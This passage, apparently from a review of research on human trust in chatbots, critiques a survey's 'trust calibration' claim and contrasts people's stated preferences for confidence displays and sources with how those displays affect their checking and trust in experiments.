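Ryser and colleagues call this behaviour "context-sensitive trust calibration". They have good evidence that people describe themselves as more careful when the stakes are high, but not that this trust is calibrated in the usual sense, because the survey did not compare people's trust with how often the chatbot was right. The researchers recruited participants through their university, LinkedIn and email, so their belief that the results are representative of people from similar cultures also seems too strong.

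### What people want and what they use

What people say they want does not reliably predict which displays will help them. Most of the interviewees preferred percentages to simple labels, but in the experiment that followed, percentages led to slightly less trust than labels. In the study by Lim, Shin and Hong, the reasoning format people liked best was one of the worst for finding errors. Operations management students overwhelmingly wanted to know how a forecasting algorithm worked, but in their class this knowledge made people less likely to follow good advice.

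Part of the reason is that survey respondents could say they wanted something without giving anything up for it. They did not have to choose between a chatbot that shows its sources and a faster one, or spend five minutes reading a source. When Kim, Vaughan and colleagues gave people real links, most opened none of them.

But people can sensibly value information that they rarely use. Someone who asks a chatbot for nine recipes and one drug dose may open a source only for the dose. A company that counted clicks would see that this user checked only one answer in ten and might remove the sources, even though that one check could have prevented serious harm. Experiments can miss this benefit too, because participants usually have little to lose if an answer is wrong.

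On one point, what people want fits the evidence fairly well. The interviewees wanted to see the relevant passage from a source next to the claim it supported, without a pop-up or a separate page to search through. This would reduce the effort of checking, which made the difference in the maze experiments. In *Show me the evidence*, where people could expand the documents within the page, those who saw no explanation usually opened all of them. Their task was to decide whether claims were true, so they had more reason to look than most chatbot users, but the contrast with the unopened links suggests that convenience also matters.
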